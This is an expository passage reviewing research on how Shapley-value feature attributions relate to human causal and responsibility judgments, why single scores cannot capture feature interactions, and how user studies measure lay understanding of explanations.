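All these comparisons use average ratings. In the conjunctive casino game, about 70 per cent of the averages were between 4 and 6 on the nine-point scale, but only 20 per cent of individual ratings were. Averages near the middle therefore came mostly from people who had chosen higher or lower ratings. *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* likewise reports that ratings clustered around several values. People tended to give all-or-nothing answers when they were confident and intermediate ones when they were not.

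As with the credit-allocation studies, a score that matches the average may match few individual answers. But a wide spread of ratings does not prove that people have lasting differences in how they think about causes. Some people may use the ends of a scale more often, and the same person might answer differently a week later.

### Responsibility in a team

Research on responsibility offers one reason people might really disagree. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) starts from a definition by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. Under this definition, a person's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that person.

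Suppose a committee of 11 elects a candidate by 6 votes to 5. Any one of the six could have changed the result by switching sides, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so N is 5 and each member has a responsibility of 1/6. The responsibilities add up to 6 for the close vote and 11/6 for the unanimous one. An additive attribution could not produce these scores, because its scores must sum to the difference from the baseline, which is at most 1 here.

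Lagnado and colleagues compared this definition with the judgments of 40 people, who rated how responsible a player called A was for the team's result in a game. Some challenges required every player to succeed, some required only one, and others combined the two rules. Participants considered how close A came to deciding the result, as the definition implies. In one challenge, A's average rating ranged from 48 out of 100, when two other players' results would have had to change before A's mattered, to 90, when A's result was decisive.

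Participants also considered how important A had seemed before anyone played. When all four members of a team failed, participants held A more responsible if the team had needed everyone to succeed than if it had needed only one success. Chockler and Halpern's definition implies the opposite, because A alone could have changed the result only if one success was enough. A model that combined A's importance beforehand with how close A came to deciding the result correlated with the ratings at 0.90, compared with 0.77 for closeness alone.

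The Shapley value does not capture this distinction between necessary and replaceable players. If all four players succeed, and the baseline is a team in which nobody does, each gets a quarter of the credit whether or not the win required everyone. Participants, however, gave A more responsibility when it did.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a player who failed while his teammate succeeded got less blame if one success was enough for the team than if both players had to succeed. The number of failures was the same in both cases, so people were not simply splitting the blame among those who failed.

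These ratings came from games with explicit rules, which left little room for different interpretations. In more complex situations, Lagnado and colleagues argue, two people can hear the same story, form different ideas of how the causes combine, and "legitimately differ" about who was responsible. They may also give different weight to a person's importance beforehand and to whether that person could have changed the result. This is a proposal rather than a finding from the games.

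This view matters for feature attributions because a list of scores does not include the model's rule. Suppose two doctors see equal positive scores for fever and cough. One assumes that either symptom is enough for a high predicted risk, and the other assumes that it takes both. They will disagree about whether treating the cough would lower the predicted risk, even though both have read the scores correctly.

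### Judging causes together

Readers may be tempted to sum additive scores, for example to find out how much two symptoms contributed together. In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) tested whether people's judgments about a pair of causes can be derived from their judgments about each cause alone.

In their first experiment, a player drew one ball from each of three urns, with a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of a coloured ball. He needed at least two coloured balls to win, and he drew three. The researchers analysed answers from 356 participants, who rated the ball from the 50 per cent urn highest, with no significant difference between the other two. They rated the pair from the 50 and 95 per cent urns clearly higher than the pair from the 5 and 50 per cent urns. If they had added or averaged their ratings of the single balls, they should have rated these pairs equally.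 This makes sense, because most wins in this game come from the 50 and 95 per cent urns.

Shapley values rank these pairs in the opposite order from participants. Calculated as for the casino game, the scores are about 0.25 for the ball from the 5 per cent urn, 0.23 for the ball from the middle urn and 0.02 for the ball from the 95 per cent urn. Adding the two scores in each pair gives 0.48 for the pair that participants rated lower and 0.25 for the pair they rated higher. Each score is a correct share of the total, but the sum of two shares does not measure what people were judging when they rated the pair.

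In the second experiment, the player could win with two purple balls or two yellow balls, and drew all four. On a scale from 1 to 9, the 311 participants gave the winning pairs an average of 7.02 and pairs with one ball of each colour an average of 4.90. The two balls with the highest individual ratings were different colours, and participants rated them much lower as a pair than either winning pair. Konuk and colleagues note that people may partly have preferred balls of matching colours. A version with two winning pairs but no matching colours would help to settle this.

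The preference for complete routes disappeared when the player drew four white balls and lost. Pairs of urns from the same route were then rated 6.37 and mixed pairs 6.19, which was not a significant difference. Konuk and colleagues also tested two models of causal judgment that predicted some of the winning rounds well. When the researchers changed only the target, from winning to losing, the models' predictions had correlations of about −0.4 with the ratings. The models worked much better when the researchers assumed that people think of losing as drawing white from every urn, although one white ball on each route is enough to lose.

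Shapley values have no such asymmetry. For the same draws, a feature's contribution to the chance of losing equals its contribution to the chance of winning, with the opposite sign. If people explain bad outcomes differently from good ones, scores that match how they explain a loan approval may not match how they explain a refusal.

### Whether people assume that causes act independently

People who do not know how causes combine may assume that each cause acts independently, so that its power to produce the effect is the same whether or not the other causes are present. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, using a story about Ling fever, an invented disease that three types of mosquito can transmit.

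The test relies on how people reason backwards from an effect to its causes. If someone has the fever, learning that one type of infected mosquito bit them makes a bite from another type less likely, because the first bite already accounts for the fever. Psychologists call this *explaining away*. If the bites act independently, it should not occur when the person is known to have no fever. Each bite then failed to transmit the disease on its own, so learning of one does not change the probability of another. But if two bites reinforce each other, having both would very probably have caused a fever, so learning that a healthy person had one bite should make a second less likely.

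Cruz and colleagues did not tell participants whether the bites reinforced each other. They analysed answers from 37 people. When a healthy person had one bite, participants answered half the time that the chance of another bite stayed the same, as independence implies, and about 42 per cent of the time that it fell, as reinforcement implies. When tests ruled out the first bite, 43 per cent of answers were "the same", 32 per cent "lower" and 24 per cent "higher".

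These results do not divide people neatly into those who assume independence and those who assume reinforcement. Anyone who consistently assumed reinforcement should have answered "higher" in the second case, but that was the least common answer. Some participants may also have overlooked small changes in probability. For a person with the fever, 66 per cent of answers were correct when the chance of the other bite should have risen by 16 percentage points, but only 35 per cent were correct when it should have fallen by 4.

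The experiment is small, and it concerns whether a cause was present, not how much it contributed. Still, it gives designers of explanations a reason not to assume that all readers will treat features as independent. Some readers of a list of scores may assume that the features' effects add up, while others may imagine that the features reinforce each other.

### From rating a cause to reading a score

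Defenders of Shapley values can reply that these participants rated causes in games and stories, not feature attributions. The participants were mostly shown the rule, whereas the user of a medical model sees a score without knowing the rule. The word "cause" may also have led them to judge something other than credit. A person can call the match the cause of the fire and still accept that the match and the oxygen should get equal credit in a calculation.

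Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, give this reply some theoretical support. They treat explanations as answers to questions about what would have happened had things been different, and derive the effects of rarity and other norms from general principles of conversation. On this account, people favour causes that are informative to mention, and there is no obvious reason to expect a formula for dividing credit to match that preference.

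The reply defends the Shapley value convincingly as a calculation, but less convincingly as an explanation, because explanations are also a form of communication. Kirfel and colleagues found that people apply their habits of causal judgment in reverse when they hear an explanation. In their example, a student must pass both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school, and is good at one subject and bad at the other. If she says "I got in because I passed anatomy", listeners infer that anatomy was her weak subject. In the experiments, people who knew how the causes combined inferred which one was unusual, and people who knew whether the cited cause was unusual inferred how the causes combined.

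A sentence such as "the predicted risk is high because of the cough" could therefore lead a patient to conclude that coughs are rare, or that the cough was necessary for the prediction. It is less clear whether a bar chart of scores has the same effect.

Other differences make it risky to transfer the exact numbers. *Causation on a continuum* notes that research on the effects of rarity has mostly used causes that are either present or absent, whereas many features, such as blood pressure or income, vary by degrees. In an experiment reported in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 people had to work out what had happened and choose an explanation, as people often must in real life. Participants showed familiar patterns of causal judgment, but their preferences departed from the predictions in important ways.

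The reversal between conjunctive and disjunctive cases is more likely to transfer, because it appeared in several kinds of task and in a large replication. It implies that when a patient has two symptoms and either is enough for a high predicted risk, a doctor who knows this rule may expect the more common symptom to have the larger score. SHAP would give the two symptoms equal scores if they occur independently. An experiment could test this by showing people the rule, the symptoms' frequencies and the scores, and asking which symptom mattered more.

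## The view that one score per feature cannot describe an interaction

For a patient with fever and cough, the Shapley values are the same under the sickness score and the additive score, although removing the cough raises one prediction and lowers the other. The objection to one score per feature is based on this loss of information, so it would hold even if every reader understood Shapley values perfectly and agreed on how to divide credit among features.

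### Dividing a payout and explaining a prediction

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question the axiom about models that are sums of other models. They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient", since the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Without this axiom, a rule could share credit equally among all the features that matter. In an additive model, a feature that adds 1 point would then get the same score as one that adds 100, which would be useless. The axiom prevents this in additive models, but the Shapley value still shares credit roughly equally when a model multiplies its features.

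Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average 0, and a case has the values 0.1 and 20. The output is 2 and the average output is 0. Learning one value leaves the expected output at 0, because the other feature still averages 0, so the expected output rises to 2 only when the second value is known. Each feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 1. Yet adding 0.1 to the first feature would double the output to 4, while adding 0.1 to the second would raise it to 2.01.

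Kumar and colleagues also show that the scores depend on which columns count as features. Suppose a clinic records each cough in two columns that always agree, and the method treats either entry as revealing the cough. The predictions stay the same, but the fever now comes after at least one cough entry in two thirds of the orders instead of half. Its Shapley value in the sickness score drops from +1 to 5 × 1/3 − 3 × 2/3 = −1/3, and each cough entry gets +7/6. The duplicate column changes the fever's score only because the symptoms interact. In the additive score, the fever would keep its +1 because its effect is the same in every order.

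The second half of the critique concerns what people want explained, which is usually why one outcome occurred rather than another. Shapley values normally explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, which may not match any real case. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings at a certain temperature if they have either of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary for long wings, even when they know which mutation the beetle has.

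Shapley values match this preference only in some cases. If the baseline is a beetle with neither mutation at another temperature, then for a beetle with both mutations, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. For a beetle with one mutation, the temperature and the mutation each get 1/2.

Other people want to know how to get a better result. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose single feature, *x*, has mean 0 and variance 1, and whose output is 2 − (*x* − 1)². The average output is 0. A person with *x* = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, so any change in *x* would lower it. But this output is 2 above the average, so the feature's Shapley value is +2, and the person might conclude that a higher *x* would help. A model with one feature has no interactions, so a curved effect is enough to make this inference fail.

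### Two models with identical scores

Reporting the interaction separately distinguishes the sickness score from the additive score, but this does not always work. The table shows two invented models that predict a treatment's benefit from the doses of two drugs.

| | No drug A | One dose of A | Two doses of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, no drug B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First model, one dose of B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
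| Second model, no drug B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second model, one dose of B | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A patient takes one dose each of drugs A and B, and two models both predict a benefit of 2. With an untreated patient as the baseline, each drug has a Shapley value of +1 in both models. But if the patient takes a second dose of drug A, the prediction rises to 3 in the first model and falls to 1 in the second.

The alone and left-out effects are also +1 in both models, and the measured interaction is 0. All these figures come from four predictions (neither drug, A only, B only, both), and the models agree on all four. The second model still contains an interaction, because a second dose of A helps only patients who do not take B.

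Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such cases are possible for a wide range of models, inputs and scores. Let *f* be the model, *x* the input, μ the distribution of baseline cases and Φ(j) the score of feature *j*. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties.

A *complete* method gives scores that sum to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction:

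Σ Φ(j) = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

This is the defining property of an additive attribution. If a model has no interactions, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), a *linear* method gives feature *j* the same score it would get if its own term, fⱼ, were the whole model. "Linear" here describes the method, and the model can have any shape. SHAP is both additive and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the input.

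The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a limited distance from its present value and the others stay fixed. The user has two possibilities in mind, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and applies some rule to the scores to choose between them. The rule's *specificity* is its lowest probability of being right across all the models that behave in the first way. Its *sensitivity* is the corresponding figure for the second way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for every rule,

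specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip reaches this limit, since it is right half the time for both rising and falling models. If a rule is right at least 90 per cent of the time for every rising model, it is right at most 10 per cent of the time for some falling model.

The proof uses a model that depends on only one feature. For such a model, the two properties imply that the feature's score equals the model's output for the given input minus its average output over the baseline cases. One can make the output rise or fall near that input, then adjust the outputs further away until the average produces any chosen score. A rising model and a falling model can therefore get the same score, so no rule based on the scores can tell them apart.

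The construction requires some baseline cases outside the range of interest and a class of models flexible enough for their output to change direction there. Neural networks of moderate size have this flexibility. The scores do reveal how the output responds in purely linear models, because their output cannot change direction.

For the models in the proof, every complete and linear attribution method gives the feature the same score, yet the user still cannot tell which way the output will move. Sarpong and Commey take the result to mean that disagreement among attribution methods is unavoidable, which is a different claim.

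### From the worst case to trained models

The theorem describes the worst case over a class of models, so a rule that fails for contrived models could still work well for the models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore consider a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, with a random value of *a*. Under their assumptions about the baseline, the score at *x* = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for between 25 and 50 per cent of the curves.

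They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they asked whether raising a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether changing the feature had an unusually large effect. Answers based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all experiments. For tables, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better. For images, every method was about as accurate as guessing.

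The image results matter less for most users, because the tests changed one pixel at a time and few people need to know what a single pixel does. The tests on tabular data are more relevant, but they also used small changes, which favours the local methods. A doctor who asks what would happen without a symptom is asking about a larger change. SHAP includes that change in its average, along with others the doctor did not ask about.

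### One number for each pair

An explanation could include a score for each pair of features as well, with a positive sign for synergy and a negative sign for redundancy. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, show that such scores can mix up different kinds of joint contribution. They measure a feature's contribution by how much it reduces the prediction error. Let G(C) be the reduction when the feature joins a set C of other features, and G(∅) the reduction when it comes first. The feature's unique, redundant and synergistic contributions are then

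U = min G(C),  R = G(∅) − U,  S = max G(C) − G(∅)

The unique part is the smallest contribution the feature makes alongside any set of other features. The redundant part is what it contributes by itself but can lose when other features are known. The synergistic part is the most its contribution can grow when other features are known.

Their test case is a three-way XOR. Three inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Someone who knows two of the inputs still has an even chance of guessing the output, and learning the third determines it. With squared error, the expected error is 1/2 until all three inputs are known, then 0. Each input therefore has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2, which is pure synergy.

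Aghilar and colleagues prove that some indices, including Shapley-Taylor, assign zero to every pair. These zeros are accurate in that no two inputs have any effect without the third, but a reader who sees only the pair scores would conclude that the inputs do not work together. Other indices, including the one behind SHAP interaction values, spread the three-way effect over the pairs, so each pair gets +1/4 or −1/4.

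The sign of the interaction depends on the output. While any input is unknown, the expected output is 1/2. If the actual output is 1, the interaction of two inputs is 0 when the third is unknown and +1/2 when it is known, which averages +1/4. If the actual output is 0, the average is −1/4. A positive interaction is usually read as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, so a reader would see synergy in half of the cases and redundancy in the other half, although the model works the same way in all of them and nothing in it is redundant.

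Aghilar and colleagues describe this as an exact failure in one minimal model, not as a universal impossibility. The problem lies with reports that stop at pairs, since a report with an entry for all three inputs together could put the whole effect there. Their alternative requires the correct answer to measure the prediction error, and an exact calculation requires the error for every possible set of features. The profile also doesn't show the direction of the effect, since it is (0, 0, 1/2) whether the inputs push the output up to 1 or down to 0.

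### Disagreement in practice

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a model on the Titanic data. It predicted that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 96 per cent chance of survival. If the explanation adds class before age, class lowers his predicted chance by 6.6 percentage points, because most second-class passengers were adults. If it adds class after age, class raises his chance by 48 points. The SHAP value for class was +24 points. LIME gave class a slightly negative weight, and its weights for age and sex also had the opposite signs to SHAP's.

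*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, using language models that stand in for customers in market research. One question offered a choice between flight A ($200, five hours) and flight B ($350, two hours). The features were the 49 words and other pieces of the question, and the output was the log-odds of the model answering "A". The baseline was the same question with its words blanked out. In a separate analysis, the features were ten small changes to the wording or layout, and the baseline was the original question.

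The table shows some results for Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta. Positive numbers favour flight A.

| Feature | Shapley value | Alone effect | Left-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$350", the price of flight B | −0.03 | −0.25 | +1.50 |
| "5 hours", the travel time of flight A | −0.20 | +0.25 | −1.94 |
| The letter "A" in the answer instruction | +0.44 | +0.69 | −1.13 |
| Putting both flights on one line | −0.08 | +0.38 | −0.38 |

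Deleting the price of flight B from the full question would lower the probability of choosing flight A from 44 per cent to about 15 per cent, but the price's Shapley value is within sampling error of zero, which makes it seem irrelevant. The letter "A" has a Shapley value far too large to be a sampling error, but its left-out effect has the opposite sign. The layout change favours flight A when it is the only change and flight B when it is the last of the ten. Its Shapley value averages these effects with many others and is close to zero.

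Mohammadi points out that a value near zero can mean either that a feature never has much effect or that it has large effects that cancel out. The distinction matters in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

Mohammadi compared the signs for four language models and three kinds of product, with 16 questions for each product. In one model most effects were zero. For the other three, the Shapley values of the words had the same sign as the alone effects in a median of 49 to 75 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and product, and the same sign as the left-out effects in a median of 66 to 78 per cent. Unrelated signs would agree about half the time if positive and negative were equally common.

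Some of this disagreement matters little, because many words had Shapley values so small that sampling error could change their sign. The blanked-out questions are also texts that nobody would write. The changes to wording and layout are better evidence, since every version was a complete question and the Shapley values were exact. For these changes, the signs agreed more often, in 70 to 88 per cent of comparisons with the alone effects and 76 to 89 per cent with the left-out effects. The words of a question depend on one another more than the columns of a typical table do, so these percentages may not apply to a model of heart disease.

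### Narrower questions and direct answers

Shapley values are still useful, and Kumar and colleagues accept them in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Mohammadi provides an example. Raising the price of flight A by $150 lowered the log-odds of choosing it by 3.25 with the original wording, but by 2.50 after all ten changes to the wording and layout. A researcher who wants to know how much of the combined effect comes from the price and how much from the wording can use the Shapley value to divide it consistently. Mohammadi reports the alone and left-out effects beside it so that readers can see what the average doesn't show.

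A person with a specific question about the model can often simply ask it. To find out what a second dose of drug A would do, run the model with two doses. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this approach works for checking whether a model responds to a feature at all. They assume a limit *L* on how steeply the output can change. The test tries *n* random changes of up to δ and reports a response if any of them moves the output by more than ε. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with a probability of at least

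1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. The number of tries needed grows quickly when features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 tries to reach a probability above 90 per cent.

This is the most practical response to the theorems, but it requires access to the model, which a patient or a loan applicant rarely has. The user also has to know which change to ask about, because the answer covers only that change.

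Another reply is that researchers should state what their scores mean. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. Researchers would report, among other things, the exact output they are explaining, the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, the size of any approximation error and the known ways the method can fail. In a worked example about credit risk, Sarpong and Commey name the training data as the baseline and warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. They regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only if researchers conceal the baseline or present their scores as the only correct ones.

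Such a checklist would prevent many misunderstandings. If the baseline were stated, a reader would know whether "+1 for cough" compares the patient with a healthy person or with the average patient. But the checklist cannot restore information that the scores have lost. The two drug models use the same baseline and the same definition of absence, so those entries would be identical for both, and a reader would still not know what a second dose does. None of the ten items specifically covers the size of the interactions, and the checklist is written for authors and reviewers, not for patients or customers.

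### The user in the theorem and human readers

Bilodeau and colleagues represent the user as a mathematical rule that turns scores into a decision, with no other information about the model or the subject. A loan applicant, by contrast, knows that a higher income seldom hurts, and a doctor knows that two drugs can be dangerous together. This knowledge can make a person's predictions much better than a coin flip, though the person may wrongly credit the explanation.

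The theorem also does not show whether people try to draw this inference. Many may take a positive score to mean only that the feature mattered, and not expect it to tell them what changing the feature would do. The theorem also does not imply that readers will disagree with one another. They could all make the same mistake, such as assuming that increasing a feature with a positive score always raises the output.

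An experiment with the two drug models could distinguish between these possibilities. Participants would see a patient's doses, the predicted benefit of 2 and the scores of +1 and +1, then predict the benefit of a second dose of drug A. The scores support neither 3 nor 1, so if most participants confidently gave the same answer, they would have to be relying on an assumption of their own.

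## How researchers test whether lay people understand an explanation

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so they infer it from what people do with an explanation or say about it. Most of the studies below used *lay participants*, people recruited without regard to training in machine learning. The table illustrates six common tests with questions about the sickness score, which is 5 with either symptom alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither.

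| Test | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Credit allocation | Divide this patient's 2 points between fever and cough. | None; researchers compare the answer with a method's scores |
| Forward simulation | Here are a new patient and an explanation. What score will the model give? | The model's actual score |
| Prediction after a change | This patient has both symptoms. What will the score be if the cough goes away? | 5 |
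| Choosing a description | Does "+1 for cough" mean that a cough adds 1 point to anybody's score, or that 1 point is its share of this patient's score? | Its share of this patient's score |
| Error detection | Someone says the model gave a patient with only a fever a score of 2. Can that be right? | No |
| Self-rating | How strongly do you agree that you understand how the model works? | None |

### What each test can show

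Lundberg and his colleagues used a credit-allocation test, which shows whether a method divides credit the way people who know the model's rule would. It does not test how those people interpret a finished score.

Forward simulation has an objective answer, but an additive attribution can reveal it. Anyone who sees a baseline of 0, +1 for fever and +1 for cough can add the numbers and get 2 without knowing how the symptoms work together. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained machine-learning models to take such tests in place of people. With LIME explanations, the trained models predicted the output correctly 94 per cent of the time after 16 examples and every time after 100. Without explanations, they reached 82 and 86 per cent. People in an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal scored 82 per cent with LIME and 71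 per cent without. The explanations contained the answer, but people could have found it there without learning how the model works.

Questions about what happens after a change are harder to answer by copying from the explanation, and they are closer to what a patient or loan applicant wants to know. Chen and colleagues asked 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 per group, whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. After 15 practice questions, the workers answered 15 more without feedback. Those given LIME explanations were right 69 per cent of the time, those given no explanation 49 per cent, and those given SHAP values 41 per cent. The difference between SHAP and no explanation was not significant.

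Even after 1,000 examples, the trained models reached only 65 per cent with SHAP values, compared with almost 100 per cent with LIME. The SHAP values contained little of the information that the question required, as expected from the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, so carelessness alone does not explain the participants' poor results with them. Testing a trained model alongside people helps show why people fail. If both fail, the explanation probably lacks the information, and if only the people fail, they had the information but could not use it.

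When participants choose between descriptions of an explanation, each wrong option can represent a particular misreading, so errors can show how participants misunderstood the explanation. Some researchers also include statements that the explanation neither supports nor rules out, to see whether readers accept them anyway. But people may recognise a good definition without being able to apply it, and they may guess the answer from the wording of the options.

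Error detection can concern a single output or the whole model. Chen and colleagues tested the second kind by asking people whether a model had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age had replaced some people's real ages. Participants saw plots that combined the explanations of 1,000 cases. They were right 67 per cent of the time with SHAP values, 48 per cent with LIME and 41 per cent with only the model's predictions. SHAP was clearly better than LIME here, although LIME had been clearly better for predicting the effect of a change, so researchers who claim that people understand one method better than another should specify the task.

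### Three tasks in one experiment

Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, gave three of these tests to the same people. Their 271 participants saw how five friends had rated ten restaurants and which restaurant a computer recommended to the group. Some participants got no explanation, some got a sentence explaining the choice, and some got the sentence and a bar chart. After six practice cases, each person answered two questions of each type. To test prediction after a change, the researchers asked which change would alter the recommendation.

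| | Forward simulation | Prediction after a change | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with no explanation | 73% | 52% | 82% |
| Correct with text | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Correct with text and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |
| Average time per question, no explanation | 52 seconds | 113 seconds | 37 seconds |

Error detection may look easiest only because its questions had two possible answers, while the others had four or more. Suppose the others had exactly four, and that everyone who did not know an answer guessed at random. In the group without an explanation, people would then have known the answer 64 per cent of the time in both forward simulation and error detection, and 36 per cent of the time in prediction after a change. So error detection may have been as hard as forward simulation. Prediction after a change was still harder, probably because people had to work out the recommendation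 several times for each question.

The explanations made no significant difference to people's combined score on the three tasks. The group without an explanation did well, perhaps because they could learn enough from the ratings and earlier recommendations. A study in which people can work out the rule from examples provides little evidence of how much an explanation helps someone who sees only one case.

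### Explanations that are partly wrong

Computer scientists often judge an explanation by its *correctness*, or how closely it reflects what the model uses. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more correct explanations make people better at forward simulation. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. Their 200 participants lived in Britain or the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree.

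The participants saw jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The AI was fictional, so the researchers knew its rule. A curve belonged to class A if a particular stretch contained an added peak, and to class B if it contained an added valley. Similar peaks and valleys occurred elsewhere by chance, so people needed a heatmap to find the right stretch. The heatmap showed them where to look but did not reveal the class.

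Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted area so that it overlapped the true stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each person saw heatmaps at only one of these levels. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who described the rule correctly |
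|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100 per cent, but the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Accuracy at 85 per cent overlap was an estimated 6.6 percentage points lower than at 100 per cent, and the data were compatible with anything from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

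The 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps averaged 69 per cent, but few of them scored close to that. Twenty-three got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others did little better than chance. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

Even among those 23 successful participants, only 12 described the rule correctly. Nine described a different pattern and two reported none. These 11 people may have learned something they could not put into words, or found a way to use the heatmap without understanding the rule. A study that used only one of the two tests would have reached a different conclusion about them.

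Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so it is unclear whether the poor heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. The AI's rule depended on a single stretch of the curve, so the results are not direct evidence about interactions, which are likely to be harder to learn from a heatmap.

### Self-rated understanding

Self-ratings are easy to collect, and they matter because people act on what they believe they understand, but they are a poor measure of what people can do. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 59 per cent of those with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, although average accuracy was close to chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question).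 At the lower overlaps, most correlations were close to zero.

The timing of ratings also matters. Waterschoot and colleagues asked people to rate their understanding before and after the six test questions, and the ratings fell. Trying to use an explanation apparently showed people that they had understood less than they thought, and a survey that asks only for ratings doesn't give them the chance to find this out.

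Many studies use rating questions that nobody has validated. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a six-item scale for one part of self-rated understanding, the feeling that one can predict what a system will do. People rate items such as "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions" from 1 to 7. Schuff and colleagues started with 60 candidate items and removed most after reviews by six experts, interviews with 25 people and a study of 200. Ratings of the remaining items were very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, was 0.96 out of 1).

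Such agreement shows that the items measure the same feeling, not that the feeling is accurate. In another experiment, 200 people studied 20 decisions by a program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then predicted its decisions on new reviews. Heatmaps made the program feel more predictable than bar charts of the same information did, but people who saw heatmaps predicted its decisions no better. Adding random noise to the program made people's predictions worse, but did not make the program feel less predictable to them.

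The correlation between felt predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05, but there was a modest positive relationship in a statistical model that also accounted for trust, time spent and other factors. The scale may therefore be useful alongside a performance test, but it cannot replace one.

### Placebo explanations

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave some participants a placebo, a bar chart of random feature scores that looked just like a real explanation. They did this because comparing an explanation with no explanation cannot show whether people benefited from its content or just from having more to look at.

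The 796 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, saw explanations of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and had to choose the more accurate model. Each participant made ten such choices. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both in New York, where the first was more accurate.

| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features |
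|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% correct | 60.2% correct |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

(Ridge and lasso regression are simple models whose own weights served as the explanation.)

With 27 features, people who saw SHAP values were right almost 20 percentage points more often than chance, but people who saw random scores also beat chance, by 10 points. Dinu and colleagues suspect that many participants ignored the scores and chose the model with the lower prediction error on the example shown, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would have been right in six of the ten cases with 27 features and five of the ten with 19, which almost exactly matches the results for random scores. The content of the SHAP values therefore accounts for only about 9 of the almost 20 points. People who saw ridge explanations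 did worse than those who saw random scores on the same data.

A placebo's random scores can mislead people who take them seriously, so a real explanation could beat the placebo and still be no better than no explanation. The safest design shows the real explanation to one group, a placebo to a second and no explanation to a third.

### Whether computed quality scores predict usefulness

User studies are slow and expensive, so developers usually compare explanation methods with computed scores. One common score removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's confidence drops. Another measures *sparsity*, or how much an explanation concentrates the credit on a few features, on the theory that short explanations are easier to read.

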